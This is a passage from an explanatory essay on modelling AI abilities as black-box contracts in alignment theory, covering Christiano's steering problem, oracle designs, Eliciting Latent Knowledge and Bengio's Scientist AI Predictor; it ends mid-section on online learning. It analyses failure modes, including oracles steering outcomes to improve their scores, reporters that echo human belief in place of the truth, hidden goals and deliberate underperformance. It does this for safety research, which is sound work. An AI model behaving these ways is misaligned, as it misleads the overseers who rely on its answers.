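# Idealised Black-Box Abilities as Modelling Assumptions in AI Alignment Theory

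## Describing an AI system by what it can do

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Part of its theory concerns machines that nobody has built yet, so theorists need a way to reason about a machine without knowing its design. One way is to assume nothing about how the machine works inside, only that it has a particular ability, such as answering questions with good probabilities, predicting the next item in a sequence, or earning a lot of reward in its environment. The theorist then works out what a programmer could build from that ability and where the construction would fail.

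The central text for this approach is alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *The steering problem* (2014). Christiano imagines a programmer who can use human-level cognitive abilities only as black boxes, components that take an input and return an output but can't be accessed in any other way. The steering problem is whether that programmer could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. A shortened repost, *The Steering Problem* (2018), keeps the question and the definitions, omits the replies to objections, and includes a note that later posts supersede most of the original.

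Christiano collected these early posts under the title *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, where "AI control" means roughly what researchers now call alignment. He explained the change of term in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). Some people had objected to the phrase "the control problem", which also differs slightly in meaning from "alignment". The control problem is how to cope with an AI whose preferences may differ from its operator's, so locking the AI in a secure box would count as a solution. Alignment means avoiding the difference in preferences altogether.

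### Running a conference

Christiano's example is a capable AI that has to run an academic conference. Its owners could try to write down exactly what makes a conference good or bad, but their requirements are so many and so varied that the list would take forever, if they could finish it at all. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers. It would then never do better than those organisers, and would probably do worse unless somebody also conveyed which features of their work matter and why. Or they could tell it to maximise the participants' satisfaction, in which case they get whatever they measure. A thorough evaluation adds a great deal to the cost of the conference, and a superficial one produces a conference built to score well on it. (If the measure is a questionnaire at the closing dinner, one should expect an excellent dinner.)

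A human organiser who cares about the event can avoid these problems without needing a definition of a good conference. Christiano wants a program to be useful in this way, which he contrasts with predicting or planning well. Researchers can define good prediction and good planning precisely, and could build machines that do both if they had unlimited computing power, but they have no precise definition of "be as useful as possible", and a faster computer would not help them find one.

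Christiano accepts that people can stay in charge and use limited AI systems as assistants, but he doubts that this arrangement scales. His examples are a million humans overseeing a billion or a trillion human-level machines, engineers approving individual Google searches, and a physics undergraduate supervising a team of world-class physicists. Oversight becomes too expensive, too slow or too hard. Unless people coordinate to prevent it, operations that drop oversight will outcompete those that keep it.

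A programmer with human-level black boxes could probably build an autonomous corporation that maximised growth very effectively, because growth is easy to define. He worries that if nobody can do the same for goals that are hard to define, the easily defined goals may prevail, and such corporations could become difficult to remove.

### Abilities as contracts

In software engineering, a contract states what a component guarantees to the code that calls it. A sorting routine guarantees an ordered list, and the caller need not know which algorithm does the sorting. Christiano treats the specification of an AI ability as a contract that fixes how well a system performs a defined task and leaves open how it does so. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides for a talk, presents the analogy in program code. A few lines import reinforcement learning from a module named "capabilities"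 and begin to define a function called "hopefully_aligned_agent". Other people's research supplies the import, and alignment theory has to supply the body of the function.

He picks abilities with two properties. Anyone can say unambiguously how well a system performs at the task, and human-level performance at it would be enough, with some programming, for human-level performance at a very wide range of other tasks. His main examples are these:

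- A question-answerer receives a statement and returns a probability that it is true.
- An online learner sees a series of examples with their labels and predicts the label of the next one.
- A reinforcement learner acts in an environment, receives rewards from time to time, and tries to collect as much reward as it can, counting later rewards for less.

(He adds a box with unlimited computation, as an extreme case.)

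Christiano defines how capable a black box must be by comparing it to a particular human, Hugh. A question-answerer is Hugh-level if its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's. A learner is Hugh-level if, after any series of examples, its next guess is on average at least as good as his. A reinforcement learner is Hugh-level if, after any history of observations, its expected performance from then on is as good as his would be. Hugh has a reasonably powerful computer, so he can, for instance, turn raw camera data into a picture before judging it.

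These contracts are strong promises because the words "never" and "any" extend them to every input the programmer might send, whereas a benchmark score describes performance only on the benchmark's items. The contracts also describe abilities at a high level. Christiano notes that "human-level" could instead refer to the brain's lower-level functions, such as perception or intuition, and that steering gets harder as the abilities become lower-level. A human given a task that does not serve his own goals may pursue his own agenda instead, and a machine built from human-like parts might be just as unpredictable.

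### When is a program as useful as Hugh?

Christiano defines usefulness by comparing projects. Let H be a box that simulates Hugh or connects the caller to a Hugh working remotely. A call to H takes as long as a call to one of the Hugh-level boxes, and a project may run as many copies of H as its resources allow. A program P is as useful as Hugh for a task X if one can efficiently convert every project that uses H to accomplish X into one that uses P to accomplish X, without much more time, computation, human labour, other resources or side effects. Computer scientists call this kind of conversion a reduction.

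Suppose a learned society plans to run its conference with forty copies of Hugh, some choosing speakers, some answering letters and one keeping the accounts. If P is as useful as Hugh for running conferences, the society can rework that plan to use P with few extra resources, and so can any other society with any other plan. Christiano's definition covers all projects because knowing that some way exists to run a conference with P is little help to a person who cannot find it. Under this definition, anyone who knows how to do the job with Hugh can find out how to do it with P.

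He moves informally from "as useful for X" to "as useful", meaning as useful for the tasks people care about most. This step is loose because a program could match Hugh on all of those tasks and still do harm elsewhere. Only the condition on side effects rules this out.

Christiano's easiest definition of "well-motivated" avoids psychology. For any human Hugh, the program must be as useful as Hugh when its boxes match his abilities. The boxes supply Hugh's competence but not his goodwill, so the program's design has to make up for the missing goodwill. The program should also improve as the boxes improve, ideally far past the human level. Beyond that level, the comparison with Hugh no longer applies, so Christiano instead asks for a system that works toward its owner's interests and is nearly as effective as the best goal-directed system anyone could build from the same abilities.

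### How developers get these abilities in practice

Developers give a modern AI system its abilities by training a neural network, not by writing each ability in code line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected information-processing units called neurons. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Data pass through the layers, and the network produces an answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the answer is wrong so that the network does better, and it repeats this over a very large body of data. Researchers call the trained network a model.

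The training method determines what counts as doing better. In supervised learning the developer supplies the right answers, while in reinforcement learning the developer supplies a reward, a number that is higher for better behaviour. In both cases the developer chooses the data, the measure of success and the network's general layout, called its architecture, and training determines the rest. For example, early layers of an image model may learn to detect edges and later layers faces, without a programmer specifying either. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company designs the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. Engineers can read every one of a model's billions of weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

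An ability specification describes something close to what a developer controls, because it is a claim about performance and training optimises measured performance. But the specification covers every input, while training measures performance only on the data the developer used.

### Three things people call a "black box"

In the steering problem, the black box is an assumed ability. The theorist assumes that the component meets its contract and may use it only through its inputs and outputs.

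Auditors also use "black-box" to describe a kind of access to a real model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe what it returns. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the activity of neurons inside the network, and white-box access adds all of them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers often get only black-box access, through an online interface and within limits set by the developer. These testers are not given a contract and must find out whether one would be true, which is hard to do with queries alone. *Expanding External Access* explains that the space of possible inputs is too large for sampling to cover efficiently, so the result depends on how skilfully the evaluator draws out the behaviour.

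How much the restriction limits an auditor depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with small neural networks and varied each auditor's size, its number of queries, and how much of the audited model it could see. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals. For detecting that a developer had passed off the model's answer to one query as its answer to another, access to the internals was decisive. Detecting lies by large language models fell between these cases, since access to one hidden layer was crucial but further layers added little. These were controlled experiments, many of them on small classifiers, so the ordering of the tasks by how much internal access helped is more informative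 than any exact estimate of how many queries could replace that access.

In *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano uses "black box" in another sense, observing that all his proposed solutions treat human judgment as a black box. They define the right behaviour by what humans would say or do under suitable conditions, without modelling why. On this approach, a judgment is a mistake if the person would change it after enough thought and explanation. A white-box method would look for the error in the process that produced the judgment. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, treats a person's behaviour as the pursuit of a goal, disturbed by noise and error, and tries to infer the goal.

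Christiano grants that the white-box approach is intuitively more promising, because an AI built on the black-box approach might know that its users were making a mistake and still not care. But he cannot see how to make a white-box method work even in principle. Given a perfect model of a person and unlimited time to think, he still does not know what algorithm could classify one of that person's utterances as an error. The choice between white-box and black-box approaches to human judgment is separate from the choice of how to treat the AI, since a proposal could examine the causes of human judgment closely and still use its AI components only through their inputs and outputs.

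### Why begin with assumptions

Describing an AI system by what it can do lets researchers start work before the system exists. Christiano argues in the 2014 text that if steering turns out to be hard, it is better to learn this early, because adding researchers late does little for work whose steps depend on one another. He also wanted a problem that was precise but still large. In his post announcing the document, he complains that safety research tends to jump from a large, vague question to a narrow, exact one, and that most of the work and most of the opportunity for error lie in that jump.

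Contracts are also attractive because they are general: a result that relies only on a contract holds for every architecture that meets it. In *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano goes further and says that a solution for reinforcement or supervised learners would imply a solution under essentially any other reasonable assumptions. In the announcement, he called it "very improbable" that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could yield human-level AI. Deep learning now underlies general-purpose AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in a range of subjects. An argument that relied on his guess about architectures would now look weak, but the contracts did not depend on that guess.

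Researchers still argue in this form. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) starts from assumptions about a training method in which AI systems argue against each other, and derives an upper limit on the share of misaligned outputs. One assumption, that the model does not deliberately underperform during training, is about the model's conduct and would not follow from a performance contract alone.

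One objection the 2014 text considers is that the rich, messy abilities AI research will produce will be much easier to use than the simple ones a theorist can state now, so the problem may go away without special effort. Christiano replies that nobody can yet name an ability, short of exactly reproducing human behaviour, that would make steering easy, and that naming one would itself be progress on the problem. He can also imagine researchers building a human-level predictor without learning much about how to make useful systems. The objection looks stronger now than it did in 2014, since people direct current models by giving them instructions in ordinary language. Christiano's question-answerer may also take statements in ordinary language, but it returns only a probability, and none of his contracts requires a box to carry out an instruction. He did anticipate part of this point, noting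 that a reward-seeking agent may understand instructions perfectly well and use that understanding only to predict what will earn it reward.

The opposite objection is that real abilities will be harder to work with than idealised ones because they will be neither clean nor reliable. Christiano mostly concedes this. He writes that many solutions will prove inapplicable and all will be incomplete, but that it is a larger leap to conclude that the ideas will have no relevance. He proposes making the problem gradually harder, with weaker guarantees on the black boxes and less manageable abilities.

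Christiano later moved partway toward the critics. In a blog post also titled *Scalable AI control*, he still recommends thinking about the steering problem, but faults it for being imprecise and for relying on abilities that may not match the ones researchers develop. He prefers to start from existing techniques and look for control methods that keep working as those techniques improve. *A possible stance for AI control research* gives arguments for both approaches. Abstract work may uncover difficulties common to many architectures, but it also relies on assumptions about future systems, which Christiano considers at least as doubtful as the assumption that current techniques will matter. Critics of this position object that the same policy, decades earlier, would have had people working on the control of expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), and he replies that this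 sounds like a reasonable use of their time.

In his announcement, Christiano says that the steering problem does not cover all of AI safety, because developers might introduce unwanted goal-directed behaviour while building the human-level abilities, either by accident or because that is the easiest way to get them.

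## A box that answers questions with probabilities

A single answer from Christiano's question-answerer is hard to judge. If the box assigns a 70% probability to rain tomorrow and the day stays dry, 70% may still have been the best answer available. Judging the box requires looking at many answers together, and the method used to do this matters a lot.

### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if, of the statements she gives probability p, a fraction p turn out to be true. This is a weak requirement. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster, who looks at the sky first, announces 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He announces 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 6. He is also calibrated, but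 his forecasts are much more informative.

A scoring rule such as the Brier score can distinguish the two forecasters. It penalises each forecast by (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The forecaster who always announces the base rate of 30% averages 0.21, and her colleague averages 0.15. A forecaster who announced 50% every day would average 0.25.

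The Brier score is also proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she really believes. If she believes p and reports q, her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report has no effect on the last term, so her average penalty is lowest when q = p. If her belief is 70%, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, and reporting 90% gives 0.25. Some natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between q and x, reporting 70% would give an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 100% would give 0.30, so she could lower her average penalty by exaggerating.

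*Safe AI from question-answering*, a post on Christiano's AI control blog, simplifies the box's output to yes or no and requires that we not expect the reference human to guess right more often than the box on any distribution of questions. This condition differs from both calibration and a good average score. The base-rate forecaster fails it. Rounded to yes or no, her answer is "no" every day, which is right 70 times in 100. But on the 40 days when her colleague expects rain, he is right 24 times and she is right 16 times.

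The condition doesn't imply calibration, even though a critic may choose the questions. A box that returned 99% whenever its internal estimate favoured yes could meet the condition while being badly overconfident. Because Christiano's longer definition includes the word "predictably", the box may also miss questions that Hugh gets right, provided nobody could have picked out those questions in advance.

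### Asking what the user would decide

Christiano uses this box to build an AI that acts. The AI chooses between two actions at a time, which is only a slight restriction because any longer message or plan can be written in binary. At each choice, it asks the box which decision the user would think was best if they considered the AI's situation at great length. It then takes the action to which the box assigns the higher probability.

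He wants the design to work even with the least helpful box he allows, a "math intuition module" that accepts only mathematical assertions. He therefore has to define every phrase in the question exactly, which he does in three steps.

1. The programmer defines "the user" as a mapping from inputs to outputs, by giving concrete examples of the user's behaviour and specifying how to learn a model from them. Nobody has to be able to carry out this learning efficiently. The specification only has to fix what the words refer to.
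2. The programmer defines "considered at great length" by describing a simple interactive environment in which the user can deliberate. The deliberation may be enormously long. The user might become smarter, found new branches of science, or simulate a whole civilisation in order to examine what each decision would lead to.
3. The user finally outputs 0 or 1, one for each action.

For the sake of a proof, Christiano assumes that the user gives each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1, then makes the final choice between two actions at random, with probabilities that differ by as much as the utilities of their outcomes. If one action leads to an outcome worth 0.8 and the other to an outcome worth 0.5, the user picks the better action with probability 0.65 and the worse one with probability 0.35. A real user would presumably just pick the better one. The randomness is useful because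 it makes a wrong answer that loses more utility also wrong more often.

### The telescoping sum

Call this AI A, and let B be any other AI that could do the same job. Christiano's theorem is that if running B has a higher expected utility than running A, according to the user's judgment after deliberation, then running B generates a collection of questions on which B's answers are more likely to be right than A's.

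To prove it, let V₀ be the expected utility of leaving every decision to A. Let V₁ be the expected utility if B makes the first decision and A makes the rest, V₂ the expected utility if B makes the first two, and so on up to Vₙ, where B makes all n decisions. At each decision the user compares two actions on the understanding that A will take over afterwards. At the first decision, A's action leads to V₀ and B's action leads to V₁. By the user's rule, the probability that B's answer is right exceeds the probability that A's is right by exactly V₁ − V₀. At the next decision the excess is V₂ − V₁. (Where A and B choose the same action, the excess is zero.) Adding these differences over all n decisions gives

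(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀,

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total is B's whole advantage over A. If that is positive, then B is more likely than A to be right on a question drawn at random from those B meets.

In a case with two decisions, leaving both to A is worth 0.6. The value of continuing with A drops to 0.5 after B's first decision and rises to 0.8 after B's second. B does worse by 0.1 on the first question, so the deliberating user would choose A's action with probability 0.55 and B's with probability 0.45. B does better by 0.3 on the second, so the user would choose B's action with probability 0.65 and A's with probability 0.35. The gaps of −0.1 and +0.3 add up to 0.2, the difference between 0.8 and 0.6. On a question picked at random from the two, B is right with probability 0.55 and A with probability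 0.45.

If Hugh takes the role of B and answers each question by his own judgment, the contract implies that he can't be expected to beat the box on any distribution of questions. A must therefore serve the deliberating user at least as well as Hugh would. A design can improve on A only if it contains a better question-answerer. Any remaining failure must come from the box violating its contract or from the deliberation failing to capture what the user values.

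But the contract has to hold very precisely. In the example, an advantage of 0.2 came from two questions, or 0.1 per question. If the same advantage were spread over a million binary decisions, B would be more accurate by an average of two parts in ten million, too little for any feasible test to detect. A box could seem as good as Hugh on every sample anyone drew and still leave its user much worse off over a long run of decisions.

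### A deliberation that nobody can run

Christiano's main objection to his own scheme is that its quality depends on what the user would output after the deliberation. Nobody can carry out the deliberation, so programmers can't check whether they have defined it sensibly. The user's experiences during the deliberation would also be nothing like ordinary life. The hypothetical user might, for example, become convinced of being in a simulation and start to behave erratically.

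For the same reason, developers could never give the box training examples of the questions it is meant to answer. They would have to train it on other questions and hope that the ability transferred. This leads Christiano to doubt more broadly whether question-answering is a good model of AI abilities, since many approaches to AI rely on finding strategies that work well in practice, and nothing in practice tests these answers. He doesn't think the problems are fatal. He expects that if the system failed, it would probably just not work, which would be harmless, and he thinks success is more likely than a malignant failure. *The state of the steering problem* calls the scheme a reasonable candidate that is hard to test and hard to adapt to more realistic abilities.

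His optimism that failure would be innocuous is less well supported. A box trained on ordinary questions might do nothing useful with this one, as he expects. But it might also give fluent, confident answers to a similar question, such as what the user would say after five minutes, and the AI would act on them as if they answered the original question.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

A developer can avoid part of this difficulty by asking only about events that will later be settled, and training the box with a proper scoring rule. But people act on forecasts, so a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A box that optimises its score might do so partly by choosing answers that make the world easier to predict.

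Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing this incentive with what they called a counterfactual oracle. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. Suppose health officials ask one how many people will catch influenza next winter. On most occasions they read the answer, and the oracle receives no score for it. On a few occasions, chosen at random, a mechanism erases the answer before anyone sees it, and the trainer scores it against the final count after the winter. Because only erased answers are scored, the oracle cannot raise its score by influencing the people who read its answers.

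The answers therefore describe a winter in which nobody saw the forecast. If the officials read an alarming number and vaccinate half the country, the number will turn out to be wrong, but the scheme will still have worked. The scheme limits the training data, because the oracle learns only from the erased answers. It also assumes that the oracle optimises only its score on the present question. An oracle that also optimised its scores on later questions could use the answers people read to make those questions easier.

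This method doesn't help with Christiano's deliberation question, "what would the user decide after ten thousand years of thought?", because erasing the answer doesn't produce a result to score it against.

### What is true and what a person would believe

For many questions the trainer has no verified answer, only people's opinions about what the right answer is. Reporting what a person would believe can then differ from reporting what is true. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center.

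Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The developers add a component, called a reporter, that answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?", and train it on cases where people can tell the right answer. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the AI has inferred about the diamond, while the other predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, for instance after a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The developers can't include such cases in the training data if the footage fools them too.

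A test of calibration has the same weakness. If people mark the answers, the reporter that imitates human belief will look perfectly calibrated, because its probabilities will roughly match how often they mark it right. A Hugh-level contract doesn't exclude that reporter either, because the reporter does no worse than Hugh on questions where the footage fools him.

### The Scientist AI predictor

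In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to specify a question-answerer that has no incentive to influence events and no bias towards human opinion. Yoshua Bengio is scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, which calls the wider programme Scientist AI. The programme's central box, the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns a probability.

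The Predictor should approximate a Bayesian posterior, which replaces Hugh as the benchmark. The posterior consists of the probabilities one gets by updating a fixed prior on a fixed dataset. The prior here favours hypotheses with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers are calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so that they depend on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on any effects the answers might have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be thin, the prior bad or the computation too short.

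They express accuracy mainly through what they call epistemic caution. With a tolerance of 10%, the Predictor fails on a query if it returns more than 95% where the ideal posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% where the posterior is above 10%. Under their assumptions, the share of such failures shrinks towards zero as training continues. This guarantee covers the queries the system will typically meet. They note that after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries, whereas Christiano's condition would let a critic collect those queries and count them as failures. The result also assumes much of what one would like to know, since it follows in a few lines from the premise that the Predictor converges on the posterior.

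#### Statements and who made them

Most text records what somebody claimed, so a model trained to continue text learns what people would say next. Bengio and colleagues require developers to convert all training data into contextualised statements of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven theorem. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the date and place of publication. "The Earth is flat" would enter the data only as a record that a certain website made the claim.

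The Predictor is then trained to explain the communication acts. Whenever a record contains a claim, the possible explanations must include the truth of the claim, as a hidden variable to which the Predictor assigns a probability. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the example of many people writing that the Earth is flat. Their number should not make the Predictor assign a higher probability to a flat Earth, because a round planet and a group of people with a false belief better explain everything else in the data. After training, a user can use the factual form to ask whether a claim is true, and would use the other form only to ask what somebody would say.

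This directly answers the problem of the two reporters in the vault, but it depends on whether the factual form comes to mean "true". Bengio and colleagues argue that it will because facts compress the data. A single fact about a chemical compound can explain lab reports, textbook entries and arguments in several languages, while a model that relied only on who says what would have to account for each separately. They list this as an assumption for developers to test, for example by checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. The argument seems strongest where the data include measurements that could contradict popular opinion, and weaker where everybody shares the same error and no measurement contradicts it.

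They don't claim to have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A component called the Explainer proposes the hidden statements that support an answer, and the Predictor must give each one a probability, so reasoning that can be put into words should be open to inspection. But the network might also contain beliefs that are never expressed as statements. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same programme, Bengio (2025) described the aim as a system whose confident answers can be trusted even though some of its knowledge may stay hidden.

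#### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues also require training to be consequence-invariant, which informally means that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, as well as subtler feedback such as saving several versions of the model and keeping the one whose forecasts did best after release. The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of publishing its own answers. If developers later observe those consequences, they may add them to the dataset for a future training run.

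The formal definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike, for every shuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Training that favoured Predictors for bringing about one future over another, equally probable one would break this symmetry.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that starts at zero on a number line and steps left or right at random. The published forecast of each step shifts the odds of that step, so a Predictor could in principle steer the marker with its forecasts. The setup stays the same if left and right are swapped. If a Predictor respects this symmetry, any pull its forecasts exert towards +5 must be matched by an equal pull towards −5 from the mirrored position, so it cannot guide the marker to +5 from both sides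 of zero. As they note, it could still guide the marker to zero, which the swap leaves in place. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries are available.

They impose the requirement on the training process because a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors that accidentally break the symmetry. They also concede that the requirement is hard to test or certify from black-box behaviour. This takes the proposal outside Christiano's original framework. A programmer who received the Predictor as a sealed box with a contract about its answers would not know how it was trained, and the safety argument depends most on that information.

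#### The guardrail and the safety bound

Before releasing an answer, surrounding code queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harmful event if the answer is released and if the system gives no answer. People choose the harmful event and describe it in ordinary language. The code converts both probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by more than a set limit. If the Predictor estimates the probability of harm at 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.70, so a limit of 0.5 would block the release. Going from one in a million to two in a million gives nearly the same rise, so for rare harms the rule in effect limits the factor by which an answer may multiply their probability. The rule is also based on the assumption that silence is safe, which would not hold for, say,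 a system that warns of earthquakes.

The same Predictor supplies the harm estimates, so it is dangerous if it underestimates harm and lets bad answers through. Bengio and colleagues define a Predictor as dangerous if its guarded use over the whole deployment would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen threshold compared with never answering. Their theorem limits the probability that training produces such a Predictor.

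They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal posterior. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

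Within each band the dangerous fraction is at most C × R, and the overall probability is an average over bands, so it is also at most C × R. For example, if at most one random Predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band, and training raised that fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The argument depends on R and C, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's messages, and the harm requires it to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They argue that C is modest because training contains no signal that favours the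 dangerous Predictors.

They say that the theorem does not assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative. But the figure is so small because it assumes independence, and the errors of neural networks are often related. A Predictor with a single misconception, such as failing to recognise harm that builds up gradually over a long conversation, might make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If one Predictor in a hundred had that misconception, the fraction would be 10⁻² again. In their appendix, they acknowledge in more technical terms that the rarity can largely disappear if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes. How often training produces such shared flaws is an empirical question, and I expect most of the disagreement about the proposal to eventually centre on it.

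Experiments could at least refute the claim that R is small. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but the search might miss some, so finding none would not prove it.

#### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers harm from hidden goals in the Predictor, but not harm from errors caused by too little data or computation, or from people misusing accurate answers. It measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimate of harm rather than by what would actually happen, so a Predictor can count as safe and still contribute to a disaster if the dataset contains no hint of the hazard.

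The ideal posterior must also be safe behind its own guardrail, which the paper assumes. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so a thousand answers that each raise the log-odds by slightly less than the limit could add up to a large increase. Bengio and colleagues leave other matters for later work, including hostile queries, interactions between Predictors, and the safety of agents built on a Predictor. They specify what converting the training data must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and they report no trained Predictor.

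LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, calls the framework "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI". The paper itself is more conditional and gives a precise list of what would have to be true for such a Predictor to be safe.

#### Objections and replies

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the proposal, objects that nobody can learn how the world works without acting on it. Passive data show that two things go together, but several causal explanations will usually fit them. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The post's author answered that this would produce an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. The 2026 paper partially addresses the objection, since its dataset may include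 the results of other people's experiments. It also simply requires the data to become informative enough about causes as they accumulate. The objection can be read as a doubt that this would happen at the frontier of research, where the informative experiments have not yet been done.

The same post points out that a harmless oracle can give dangerous advice. Asked how to cure cancer, it might return a plan whose third step is to build an autonomous AI. The guardrail should catch such a plan if the Predictor foresees the harm and people thought to specify that kind of harm.

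Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, made the related criticism that an oracle is too easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then take the action with the highest probability. Bengio agreed and said that he intends to build agents this way, by asking for the probability that an action meets both the user's goal and a safety goal. This is close to Christiano's construction, but it asks about goals instead of the user's deliberation. Bengio thinks the danger is that a clever search over actions may find cases where the Predictor is wrong. He proposes having the Predictor estimate how reliable each answer is and rejecting the doubtful ones. That would help only if those estimates remain accurate for the actions the search finds.

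*AI Safety* (2026) gives the Predictor a smaller role. It treats Scientist AI as one component that anticipates risks, for instance when an agent proposes to install a software patch, and recommends surrounding it with independent verification and operational controls. A flaw in the Predictor would then have to get past other checks before it did any damage.

### Calibration in trained language models

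Researchers can measure how well existing language models meet the weaker standard of calibration, often by using the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's error on a set of multiple-choice exam questions as 0.007 after its initial training on text and 0.074 after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The initial training uses the logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper, while post-training largely rewards answers that people prefer.

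In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) restored a scoring rule in the later stage of training, reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it doesn't penalise wild guesses. They had the model state its confidence along with its answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward. If an answer is correct with probability p and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately.

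A logarithmic penalty can reward a wrong answer more than an honest one. If an answer has an even chance of being right and the model reports 50% confidence, it would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model could earn 0 instead by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. The Brier penalty is bounded and doesn't create this incentive.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, ordinary reinforcement learning left a small open model with a calibration error of 0.37. The new reward reduced the error to 0.03 with almost no change in accuracy. The choice of reward therefore contributes a lot to poor calibration after post-training, and developers can correct much of the problem where they have answers to check against.

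Forecasting questions are a harder test because nobody knows the answers when the model responds, so it can't have memorised them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which puts such questions to models and people and scores their forecasts once the outcomes are known. In October 2025 it reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 for the best model it had tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. That model dates from early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about the present gap. But one could check a Hugh-level claim in the same way on a fixed set of questions, with the superforecasters in Hugh's place.

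Researchers can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other even when the questions will never be resolved. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2025) generated sets of logically related questions, such as an event and its negation, whose probabilities should add up to 1. They measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could make by betting against the forecasts. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores once the events were settled.

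A developer could apply this kind of check even to Christiano's question about the user's deliberation. Inconsistent answers would be a clear warning, but consistent answers would be weaker evidence, because a box that reported what a sensible person would believe could also be consistent.

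## A box that predicts the next item in a sequence

A sequence predictor has one advantage over a question-answerer, which is that the trainer can score each prediction once the next item arrives. The trainer doesn't have to work out what somebody would conclude after ten thousand years of thought. The sequence might be daily temperatures, words in a document or a human supervisor's decisions. Christiano's contract for this ability, the online learner, compares each guess with Hugh's. Learning theorists use a weaker guarantee, which they can prove for simple algorithms. It limits the learner's total loss over many guesses, but any single guess can still be bad.

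### Regret against a class of experts

Online learning runs in rounds. In the version that *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) describes, a forecaster has a set of experts to consult, where an expert can be any rule for making predictions. In each round every expert makes a prediction, the forecaster makes her own without knowing the outcome, and the outcome then fixes a loss for each of them. Her regret after T rounds is

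(her total loss over the T rounds) − (the total loss of the single expert who did best over those rounds).

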